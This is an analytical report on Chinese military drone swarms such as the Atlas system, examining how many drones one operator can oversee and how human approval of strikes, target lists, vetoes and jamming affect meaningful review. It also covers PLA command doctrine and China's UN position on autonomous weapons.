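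Not every drone in a swarm attacks, which lowers *N* further. 环球网 published a longer Chinese text from the programme that showed Atlas. In it, the engineer Zhang Wei describes one group of drones sealing off an area, a few drones searching and tracking, and another group circling in reserve to replace drones that the enemy destroys.

A unit that must review *N* separate targets in time *T*, spending time *r* on each, needs *N* × *r* / *T* reviewers, rounded up. At 30 seconds per target, it needs five people to review 96 targets in 10 minutes and ten people to review 200. In either case, the unit would have about 20 drones per reviewer, even if a single operator gave all the swarm's orders and television reported a ratio of 1:96 or 1:200.

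Allowing more time helps as much as adding reviewers. One person could review 96 separate targets in 48 minutes, or 200 in an hour and 40 minutes. That might be fast enough for parked aircraft or fuel tanks, if the drones can circle that long or arrive in waves, but a mobile missile launcher may have driven away by then.

An attack straight from the launchers leaves far less time for review. If two Atlas launchers fired 96 drones in two minutes and 21 seconds, and each drone took the same time to reach its target, the attacks would be spread over the same period, and one person could review only four of them.

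Targets that appear together cause delays even when one person can review them all. If a swarm finds eight vehicles at once, the operator doesn't start reviewing the last one until three and a half minutes later. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than two kilometres in that time, so a drone has to keep following it and sending new pictures. Otherwise, the operator would be approving an attack on a place the lorry has left.

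*r* is the least certain value in the calculation. A reviewer may have to study an image, compare it with a description of the target, look for civilians and check where friendly troops are. If the reviewer must also ask a commander and each case takes three minutes, only three reviews fit into 10 minutes. If the reviewer just presses a button every five seconds, 120 fit, which is more than enough for 96 separate targets. An army could therefore truthfully claim that a person approved every target, even if that person had hardly looked at any of them.

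Research on drone operators has found that their performance falls markedly once they are busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the 20 reviews to 14.

### Five ways to authorise attacks

A commander doesn't have to authorise attacks one at a time. The table compares five arrangements for an attack on 96 separate targets.

| Arrangement | Decisions during the mission | If the radio link fails | Fit with 1:96 and 1:200 |
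|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | 96 | Drones without approval don't attack | Only with few targets or plenty of time |
| A person approves a list before launch | None | Attacks can continue | Fits both |
| A person approves a type of target within an area | None, or one if the order comes in flight | Attacks can continue | Fits both |
| A person can veto each attack | Up to 96 | Depends on the design | Fits both, but the operator may miss attacks |
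| Nobody reviews anything after launch | None | Attacks can continue | Fits both |

When a person approves each target, a drone that finds a suspected radar sends a picture and circles until it gets an answer, so an operator who falls behind delays the attack. This arrangement offers the most protection against a software mistake, and it is the only one of the five that a high ratio of drones to operators can make impractical. One operator could use it with 200 drones and 10 targets, but not with 200 drones that must hit 200 targets within a few minutes.

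A list works for fixed targets, such as bridges and fuel tanks. Staff can check each entry before the drones take off, when they have more time and more colleagues to help. If each of 96 targets takes half an hour to check, six analysts could finish in an eight-hour day. This review could be far more careful than a 30-second look at a screen, even though the operator makes no decisions during the flight.

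However, a list gets out of date. A hangar that was empty when an analyst checked it may hold a repair crew when the drone arrives. Reserve drones add to the delay. If the enemy shoots down the first attacker and a replacement needs ten minutes to arrive, the approval is ten minutes older when the replacement strikes.

A person can approve a type of target without knowing where the targets are. For example, the order might be to destroy any mobile radar in a certain valley during the next half hour. The person approves a description without seeing the particular vehicle, so this is not engagement review. Protection against mistakes comes from the limits in the order and the software's ability to recognise radars. A mistake might waste a drone on a wreck in an empty desert, or hit a bus on a road with civilian traffic.

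Under a veto, as in Cummings and Mitchell's most automated software, an attack goes ahead unless the operator objects. Targets that the operator does not get to review are therefore still attacked, which would not happen if each attack needed approval.

Suppose software wrongly identifies one target in 20, or about five of 96 separate targets. An operator who reviews 20 targets in 10 minutes would see about one of those mistakes. If each attack needs the operator's approval, the other 76 attacks don't happen in that time. If the operator can only veto attacks, all 76 go ahead without review, including about four against the wrong target.

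"No review after launch" covers two very different situations. A soldier may look at a particular vehicle, decide to destroy it and launch a drone that flies there without further contact. In that case, the engagement review took place before launch. Or a soldier may launch 96 drones to hunt for anything that resembles an armoured vehicle, and nobody reviews any target at any point.

Armies can combine these arrangements in a single mission. A commander might let the swarm attack radars on an uninhabited ridge without approval but require approval for each attack on a vehicle near a village. The ratio would stay at 1:96, while the number of attacks that a person reviews could change from one minute to the next.

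### What "autonomous strike" meant in the Atlas demonstration

In the March broadcast, Zhang announced an "autonomous strike" after the swarm identified the command vehicle by itself. This is the most direct remark in either broadcast against the idea that a person reviews each attack, but it doesn't make clear who decided to hit the vehicle.

In the longer text on 环球网, the swarm's main job was to strike the command vehicle among the three targets. Someone had therefore chosen the kind of target and the place before the swarm began searching. The software then worked out which of the three objects matched the order.

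The Chinese word for "autonomous", *zizhu*, covers many kinds of action. The same text also uses it for how the drones adjust to air currents. In an autonomous strike, a drone might steer itself after a person has approved the target, much as a heat-seeking missile steers itself after a soldier fires it. The term could also mean that the drones coordinate to select which of them attacks, or that the software decides to attack without a person's approval.

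A person probably had time to approve the attack, because 环球网 reported that the system identified the vehicle before the launcher opened. An operator could have confirmed the target from a scouting drone's picture and then ordered the launch. Even after launch, a drone flying at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour would take three minutes to reach a target five kilometres away, which is long enough to check the target again.

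The English material from CCTV+ contains two weak hints of a human decision. Zhang said that "we will carry out" the strike, but engineers often say "we" when they mean their machine. The shot list also includes a screen showing the "designated target", which either software or a person could have designated. Neither language version mentions anyone giving permission.

The operator may therefore have approved this particular vehicle, or may only have approved command vehicles as a type. The range had only one command vehicle, so either kind of approval would lead to the same attack. The results would have differed if there had been five command vehicles, or if the software had picked the wrong object and been set to attack unless someone objected. A few seconds of footage of the operator's screen at the moment of identification could have resolved this by showing a request for approval, a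 countdown to a veto, or neither.

The demonstration also provides little evidence that the software could work without a reviewer. CCTV showed only one correct choice among three targets, and a system choosing at random would be right a third of the time. One correct choice is too little to estimate how often an operator would need to correct the software.

NDTV's summary of CCTV's January report on more than 200 drones also doesn't explain whether a person orders a drone to switch from searching to striking, whether the drones negotiate the switch among themselves, or whether they can do so only within limits a person has set. Any approval would have to come before that switch.

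### What happens when the signal fails

If Atlas drones can finish a mission with no signal, as claimed, that seems to rule out human review. The Chinese text does not present this as something the drones can already do, although the Foreign Policy Research Institute treated it that way.

Zhang lists three directions for drone swarms. The first is interaction without communication. He writes that "the goal is" (*mubiao shi*) for drones to understand their companions' intentions well enough to know how to complete the task together with no signal at all. The second is navigation without satellites. The third is "large-scale full autonomy", in which many kinds of unmanned machines, possibly in the air, on land and on water, act together without a human operator.

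These match the remarks the institute quoted, so the English version probably left out the words that marked them as goals. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post's account of the same television series, also describes full autonomy as something Chinese researchers hope to achieve. The remarks are therefore poor evidence that an Atlas drone can already attack after losing contact with its operator.

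Zhang's remarks are better evidence of what CETC wants to build. His description of the third goal ends with machines that "have the final say" themselves (*ziji shuo le suan*). He was talking about unmanned machines acting together in general, not about permission to fire. Still, an engineer who wanted to reassure viewers that a person would have to approve every attack would be unlikely to choose that phrase.

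A swarm that can finish its mission without a signal might still attack only targets that a person has reviewed. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a radar ten minutes into a flight, and jamming cuts the link two minutes later. The drone can carry out the approved attack, but the operator can no longer stop it. If the jamming instead starts at minute eight, before the drone has found the radar, the drone can finish the mission only by choosing the target without a new decision from the operator.

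Designers must decide in advance what a drone does in the second case. It could fly home, circle until the link returns, attack only targets from an approved list, or attack anything of the approved type. With the first two options, an operator still approves each target, but an enemy can stop the attack with a jammer. With the other two, the swarm can still attack under jamming, but the operator can't correct a mistake. CCTV did not report which option Atlas's designers chose.

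As NDTV summarises it, Xiang's remark about jamming in the January broadcast covers route planning and searching but not striking. The drones might keep searching but wait for the link to return before attacking. They might also attack on their own, but Xiang's remark is not evidence that they do.

### What Chinese sources say about the decision to strike

Li Jiafu's 2018 scheme requires human intervention for strikes, but the requirement is loose. Approving each target would satisfy it, but arguably so would approving a target list before launch or watching with the power to veto. Li's article also doesn't bind any unit, and it appeared eight years before the Atlas broadcast.

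Chen and Stewart's April 2025 survey of Chinese writing supports Li's distinction between strikes and other tasks. They found that Chinese authors stressed autonomy only for non-lethal tasks, and that no paper on swarms described an autonomous physical attack. If Chinese engineers had been openly designing swarms that attack without permission, Chen and Stewart should have found some sign of it.

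The silence may have other causes. Military institutes can keep work on attacks secret, and authors may avoid a subject on which China's diplomats have taken a public position. A paper can also supply most of what an autonomous attack needs without describing one. Once software can recognise targets, divide them among drones and guide each drone to its target, the only remaining step is to attack without a person's approval.

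The July 2026 review of loitering-munition swarms by Zou and colleagues covers weapons built for physical attack, but its abstract doesn't mention any point at which a person approves a strike. A technical abstract wouldn't necessarily describe command procedures, so the omission is only weak evidence that no person reviews each attack.

The abstract mentions poor communications. An operator can't approve targets in flight over a link that keeps failing, so engineers who expect bad links have a reason to have the operator approve them before launch.

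*Machines in the Alleyways*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests more strongly that a person would not review each attack. It summarises an article in the magazine The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for urban combat, particularly in a war over Taiwan. According to this summary, the PLA wants to delegate battlefield decisions to AI, which would allow strikes with "minimal human oversight".

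That phrase is an outside interpretation of Chinese research, and "minimal" oversight could include a person vetoing attacks or approving the type of target. Such limited oversight would still be worrying in a city, where civilians, soldiers and vehicles are close together and a description such as "armed person" or "military vehicle" is more likely to match the wrong target than at sea.

In one Chinese account, another urban weapon needs a person's permission to fire. Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), an article from the state-run newspaper China Daily, describes four-legged robots that China North Industries Group, a state-owned arms maker, calls "robotic wolves". They can map their surroundings, plan routes and share information as a team, and some carry rifles, small missiles or grenade launchers. After locking on to a target, they send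 information to human controllers, whom the article calls "the final decision-makers", and wait for permission to fire.

Tom's Hardware reports the same rule from the television series that featured Atlas. It adds that one soldier can control a group of the robots by voice, with a special glove or with a control stick attached to a rifle, without directing each one. Chinese designers evidently think they can give one person a group of machines and still require that person to approve each strike.

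The example is hard to apply to 96 drones. A legged robot can stop behind a wall while it waits for an answer, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. At an assumed 150 kilometres an hour, it covers more than a kilometre during a 30-second review. It can circle, but that uses battery power or fuel and gives the enemy more time to shoot at it. The robots' weapons also reach only a few hundred metres, so the soldier may be able to see the target directly.

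The company was offering the robots to foreign buyers, so it had a commercial reason to stress human permission. And a soldier under fire may approve whatever the robot proposes. Unlike the accounts of Atlas, though, the article states what happens between finding a target and attacking it.

The difference within the television series has at least two possible explanations. Atlas may work differently, with a person approving the attack before launch or approving a type of target. Or the programme's makers may have thought approval too obvious to mention, since everyone at the planned test knew what the drones were going to hit. The second explanation is plausible for a demonstration, but it wouldn't apply to a battle in which nobody knows the targets beforehand.

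A weapon may also be able to attack by itself even if its users seldom let it. In a publication on AI and nuclear weapons, the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, described autonomous engagement as "usually the last option" for the weapons of the time, because their intelligence was low. It expected better sensors and algorithms to make autonomous combat between weapons commonplace. In this account, users hold back for a technical reason, so their restraint would weaken as the software improved, unless armies had other reasons to keep approving targets.

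Li's principle, the robots' firing permission and the task in the Atlas demonstration suggest that a person decides, at some point, that a strike should take place. They are much weaker evidence that one operator reviews every target when dozens of drones attack dozens of targets, because Li doesn't specify how many targets a decision may cover, the robots work in comparatively small numbers, and Atlas attacked one vehicle.

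### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for UN talks in Geneva, classes an autonomous weapon as unacceptable if it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target or circumstances, and learns beyond what people expect. A weapon that lacks any one of these features falls outside the proposed ban, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US Military Academy.

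The operator-to-swarm ratio is not one of the five conditions, and it can't be used to determine whether a weapon meets them. A swarm of 200 drones with one operator would fall outside the ban if the operator could still call it off, even if no one reviewed any of its attacks. A single drone with its own operator could meet all five conditions if the operator only switched it on.

China also describes acceptable autonomous weapons, which must always remain under human control and which people must be able to suspend at any time. A swarm that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its link would not qualify, because nobody could suspend it until the link returned. But if it could tell targets apart and learned nothing new in flight, it might not count as unacceptable either.

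China's *Working paper* (2025) for the same forum repeats general principles and offers no new definition. UN talks in November 2026 left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

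## Have PLA units adopted these ratios, and what stands in the way?

No public evidence shows an ordinary PLA unit using a ratio of 1:96 or 1:200. Chen and Stewart reported in April 2025 that they had found no public sign that China's swarm prototypes were fully operational. Later news about PLA units has not provided one.

The PLA may be hiding such units, but it doesn't hide most of its new equipment. According to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026), it regularly uses state media to show off the drones, robot dogs and other unmanned systems in its live-fire drills. It would probably also publicize a soldier from an ordinary brigade controlling 96 drones.

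### What units have shown in public

In a 2021 exercise, the PLA flew 40 to 50 quadcopters. Even if one operator controlled them all, the ratio would have been only about half the Atlas figure. Quadcopters are also easier to fly in a group than the fixed-wing drones in NUDT's test.

A 2023 report described drone reconnaissance that may not have involved a swarm. Footage seldom shows whether drones are a swarm, because ten drones with ten pilots can look much like ten drones that coordinate with each other. It is better evidence of a swarm if one drone drops out and the others cover its area without an order from a person.

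In July 2025, CNA (2025) still described swarm attacks on ships as something the PLA "could" do in a conflict, launching the drones from land, ships or aircraft.

Footage of serving units from August 2026 shows other uses of drones. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) is a video of army drones scouting and striking an unmanned boat. Its caption doesn't mention a swarm or give the number of drones or operators. Liang (2026) reported in *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* that state media showed three types of air force drone working together that same week. In that footage, two aircraft return home after their mission and a GJ-3A, an armed reconnaissance drone, takes over tracking.

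Three separate crews following a timetable could manage that kind of coordination. The GJ-3A probably weighs more than six tonnes at take-off, according to the editor of a Beijing aviation magazine. An air force gains much less from assigning many drones to each operator when it flies a few large aircraft for many hours than when it flies hundreds of small attack drones.

The J-20 maintainer's claim is still the clearest sign of a combat unit trying out a new division of work between people and drones. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, his unit, the 9th Aviation Brigade at Wuhu in eastern China, helped test "coordinated penetration", in which fighters and drones work together to get through enemy defences.

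None of these reports gives a unit's overall ratio of operators to drones, which could differ considerably from the ratio during one flight. Even if one operator could handle 96 drones alone, a unit would need at least three operators working eight-hour shifts to keep them ready day and night, for a staffing ratio of 1:32 at best.

### What CETC considers unfinished

The maker of Atlas has described how far the technology still has to go. In an article published on 6 September 2026, CETC's research institute wrote that China was speeding up its move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment. It warned against being impressed by numbers alone, then assessed Chinese swarms on five abilities. Liang summarised the results.

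| Ability | What CETC says China has achieved | What CETC says is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of similar drones recover by themselves from losses, interference and broken communications | The same resilience in mixed swarms of air, land and sea machines when an enemy blocks their signals |
| Situational awareness | Drones pool their sensor data to pick out targets, detect camouflage and fix positions | A good understanding of small targets against a cluttered background |
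| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan paths and reassign tasks | New tactics, and adapting to what an enemy does |
| Mission execution | Quick launches, and a full sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination between air, ground and sea machines, and between the armed services |
| Learning | Software improves through trial and error and simulated opponents | Learning entirely by itself during operations |

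Apart from recovering from losses and interference, the achievements are mostly things a swarm can do without an opponent. The gaps would give an operator more to do in combat. Software that has trouble with small targets in clutter will send the operator more doubtful images from a town than from a test range, and if it can't adapt to an enemy's moves, a person has to change the plan. The number of drones one operator can manage on a test range could therefore be too many in a war.

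CETC recommended that developers start from what users need instead of copying one another, and that the industry agree on common standards so that different systems can work together. It wanted researchers to concentrate on coordination, mixed swarms and resistance to jamming, and called for frequent demonstrations and realistic drills to make the systems ready for combat sooner. The admissions are fairly credible because a company that sells swarms has little reason to invent these shortcomings. But as a large state company, CETC would also benefit if the government cut duplicate projects by smaller rivals and adopted common standards that CETC could help write.

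Liang mentions a July 2026 CCTV report that Chinese civilian meteorologists had used drone swarms to observe the whole landfall of Typhoon Noul, a first for China. Flying in a typhoon tests whether drones can stay in the air, but not whether they can cope with radio jamming or decoys.

### Chinese doubts about commanding large swarms

Chen and Stewart's survey records several practical objections from Chinese authors. One warned that commanding many unmanned systems may "cause chaos". Software can keep the drones within a swarm apart, but it doesn't necessarily keep separate swarms apart. A brigade with five operators at 1:96 would have 480 drones sharing the sky with its own helicopters and artillery shells. Someone would have to divide the airspace, targets and radio frequencies among the five swarms. Swarms from different manufacturers might not be able to exchange positions, which is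 one of the problems CETC's common standards are meant to solve.

Other authors pointed out that staff must rewrite orders so that machines can read them. An officer ordered to support a river crossing can work out which bank matters, when the support should end and why the bridge should stay standing, but software needs coordinates, times, target descriptions and a rule about the bridge. A high ratio can therefore move work from the console to the headquarters, where staff have to write more exact orders. It also increases the effect of their mistakes, because one wrong coordinate in a group order can send 96 drones to the wrong place.

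There was also a complaint in 2018 that the PLA lacked operating rules for these systems. Such rules would have to settle who may launch a swarm, who takes it over if the operator's vehicle breaks down, and when the operator must call it back. The PLA may have written these rules since then without publishing them.

The complaint that troops lacked training is more recent. In May 2026, The Star reported on an article that urged commanders to use new equipment boldly and train for complicated, high-intensity conflict, which the newspaper called a rare warning for the PLA. The advice suggests that some units were holding back new equipment, perhaps for fear of damaging it. This is a particular problem for swarms because operators need practice with lost drones, false targets and broken links, all of which a cautious commander would avoid in a drill.

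A further objection is that damage assessment, or checking whether an attack succeeded, is slow, and the delay wastes drones. Suppose each drone has a 60 per cent chance of destroying a radar. If three attack together, they destroy it about 94 per cent of the time and always use up three drones. If they attack one after another and stop once the radar is confirmed destroyed, the chance of success is the same, but they use only 1.56 drones on average. Against 32 radars, that is about 50 drones instead of 96.

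The second method works only if the swarm can assess the result of one attack before the next drone attacks. If that takes ten minutes and the drones can't circle for that long, the commander has to send all three at once. Poor damage assessment can therefore raise the operator-to-swarm ratio, since the same operator needs nearly twice as many drones to do the same job. CETC says its swarms can already assess damage but, in Liang's account of its article, doesn't say how long that takes.

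Two PLA Daily articles from 2026 express a broader doubt about how much technology helps commanders. On 5 November, PLA Daily argued that better sensors and faster computers had made the battlefield much more transparent but had not removed uncertainty from command. Uncertainty was now harder to see and present in every link of the chain. On 21 June, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao similarly wrote that too much information can create new kinds of uncertainty. They advised commanders to practise deciding with incomplete information instead of waiting for a complete picture.

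A swarm operator's screen can hide uncertainty. Suppose a drone's camera, its recognition software, the radio link and the display each give correct and current information 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All four are right at once only about 81 per cent of the time, but the operator sees a single symbol marked "radar" and may treat it as at least 95 per cent reliable.

### A chain of command too slow for drones

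The PLA's own newspaper has also published complaints that units wait too long for permission to act. The opening article in the series of commentaries that began on 30 July 2026 called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations", DroneXL reports. Under mission command, a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate. Scattered units without real-time orders would have to decide for themselves how to carry out their superior's intention.

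The 18 October commentary by Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin is the most detailed. They wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They also argued that long-range weapons can easily find and hit a large, fixed headquarters, and that a unit that already has authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

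The article is less radical than English reports may make it sound. In PLA Daily's accompanying summary, centralised and unified command is the premise, and "dynamic authorisation" is one of several mechanisms within it. Shi and Zhao keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central command and say that delegation has limits. Their proposal to widen a frontline unit's authority under sudden threat therefore concerns tactical decisions. A swarm operator would face such decisions, although the commentary is about units in general.

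On 2 November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the PLA's Air Force Research Institute described Ukraine's Delta system, which gives frontline units shared data on targets. A unit that has been given authority beforehand can strike a target inside its assigned area without asking again. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote. Their article appeared on the newspaper's page about foreign armies, so it is weaker evidence of PLA plans than a commentary on the PLA's own methods would be.

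Delta's two conditions would be easy to apply to a swarm because software can check whether a target lies inside a boundary and whether a commander has given authority for that area. An army could therefore adopt the rule for its soldiers and later let drones follow it too, but the drones would lack a Ukrainian soldier's ability to decide not to fire after receiving permission.

Earlier in the year, on 6 September, PLA Daily had also promoted small units, describing a shift from massed forces to scattered ones that can scout, carry out raids and guide the fire of others independently. That gives a commander reason to give each unit a few drones rather than put a hundred under one console. A small unit that carries its own drones will have a low ratio of drones to operators, however good the software is.

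Li Feng reported in PLA Daily on 28 June 2026 that battalion and company commanders in an air force air-defence regiment in northern China used to control all the equipment and crews themselves, which made the chain of command too long and the unit slow to react. The regiment delegated some of this control by dividing its force into modules, for tasks such as low-altitude defence and ammunition supply, and putting trained sergeants in charge of them.

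The change didn't go smoothly at first. Qin Jinchuan, a sergeant in charge of a missile-launching module, submitted a plan for moving his unit, and his superiors rejected it on the spot because it covered the operating procedure but not concealment, emergencies or ammunition. After more training, commanders needed to give the sergeants only the core task. The sergeants could decide for themselves how to prepare their people for combat, move in convoy, camouflage a position and pack up the equipment. Li doesn't list opening fire among these decisions.

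This limited freedom shows that the PLA is willing to let junior people make routine decisions when delay is harmful, but it doesn't show that a sergeant may choose a target. A swarm operator with similar authority could decide when to launch, which route to use and how to replace lost drones, while an officer still approved strikes.

Zhu and Cai's article gives a reason for drawing the line there. They want commanders to control key points and key forces precisely, without interfering so much that subordinates lose their initiative. How closely commanders control a unit should depend on the mission, the surroundings and the subordinates' ability. This resembles command by intervention, except that the subordinates are people. A strike by dozens of drones would presumably count as a key point, so their advice could justify controlling the attack closely and everything before it loosely.

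### Will the party let officers decide?

DroneXL reports that US analysts doubt it, more for political reasons than technical ones, because an officer who acts without asking may also act against the party's wishes. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (2026) found that some PLA researchers want to adopt mission command to cope with the growing demands of war, but that this conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control.

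The PLA's practice may lag behind its doctrine. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, writes that the doctrine prescribes mission command, but Xi Jinping's concentration of power and insistence on party discipline work against it. *The PLA and Mission Command* describes a strict top-down structure that leaves no room for flexible interpretation of orders. According to that study, Xi encourages innovation in technology and weapons more than creative thinking that might depart from party guidelines. This would explain why China can build drone swarms faster than it can decide what their operators are allowed to do.

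The PLA's habits may be as hard to change as its rules. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, argues that the PLA's culture discourages innovation and departures from high-level directives, and that the PLA interprets foreign wars through its existing faith in intelligent weapons and swarms. If so, PLA readers may take the speed of drone warfare in Ukraine as a reason to buy more autonomous drones, and pay less attention to the freedom Ukrainian units have in using drones.

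Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) notes that China's leaders have long worried about rigid, over-centralised command, so they have their own reason to loosen it. But the same article adds that the US military supports mission command in theory, while people often complain that its commanders micromanage. An army can endorse the idea for years without its officers practising it, so a series of newspaper commentaries is weak evidence that Chinese officers will soon have more freedom.

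### Why a high ratio may suit central command

A high ratio may require less trust in junior officers than this debate implies, because it puts more force under fewer people. Suppose a force has 960 attack drones and each leader can direct at most four subordinates. With one pilot per drone, the force needs 960 pilots and five levels of leaders above them (240, 60, 15, 4 and 1 people). With one operator per 96 drones, it needs ten operators and two levels of leaders (3 and 1 people).

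If a request for permission takes 30 seconds at each level, it reaches the top in two and a half minutes in the first force and one minute in the second. The army would shorten the chain that Shi and Zhao complain about without giving anyone new authority. It would also have to train and politically vet only ten operators instead of 960 pilots. The Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly expects that swarms with AI would let the PLA use more drones with the same number of people and the same training, or perhaps fewer people and less training.

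Such a force would also fit the division of labour that PLA Daily has recommended, in which humans plan and AI executes with some human oversight, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). A commander who distrusts the judgement of subordinates may find it easier to delegate to software, which does not question orders, than to a lieutenant. *The PLA and Mission Command* similarly expects soldiers and officers to increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decision-making.

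The saving is smaller if commanders want to approve every attack. Ten operators whose drones find 960 separate targets will send the commander as many requests as 960 pilots would. The requests pass through fewer levels, but the commander still has to answer them all. Central command therefore works best with a high ratio when the commander approves a plan, a list or a type of target and leaves the individual attacks to the software.

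A high ratio can also make commanders less willing to delegate to the operator. A sergeant who misjudges a situation with one drone can destroy one vehicle, but the same mistake with 96 drones could start a much larger fight, perhaps against the party's wishes. On peacetime patrols near Taiwan, for example, a commander might trust a junior pilot with a single armed drone but want a senior officer beside anyone who controls a swarm.

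Concentrating control in a few operators also creates the weakness that Shi and Zhao want to remove. An enemy would have to find 960 pilots to stop the first force, but only ten operators to leave the second without human direction. *The PLA and Mission Command* warns that dependence on central orders and automated decisions leaves the PLA open to enemy interference and cyberattack. Drones that carry on after losing contact would reduce the risk of a failed mission, but the commander would no longer control the attack. A second operator in another vehicle, ready to take over, would keep a person in charge but halve the number of drones per operator.
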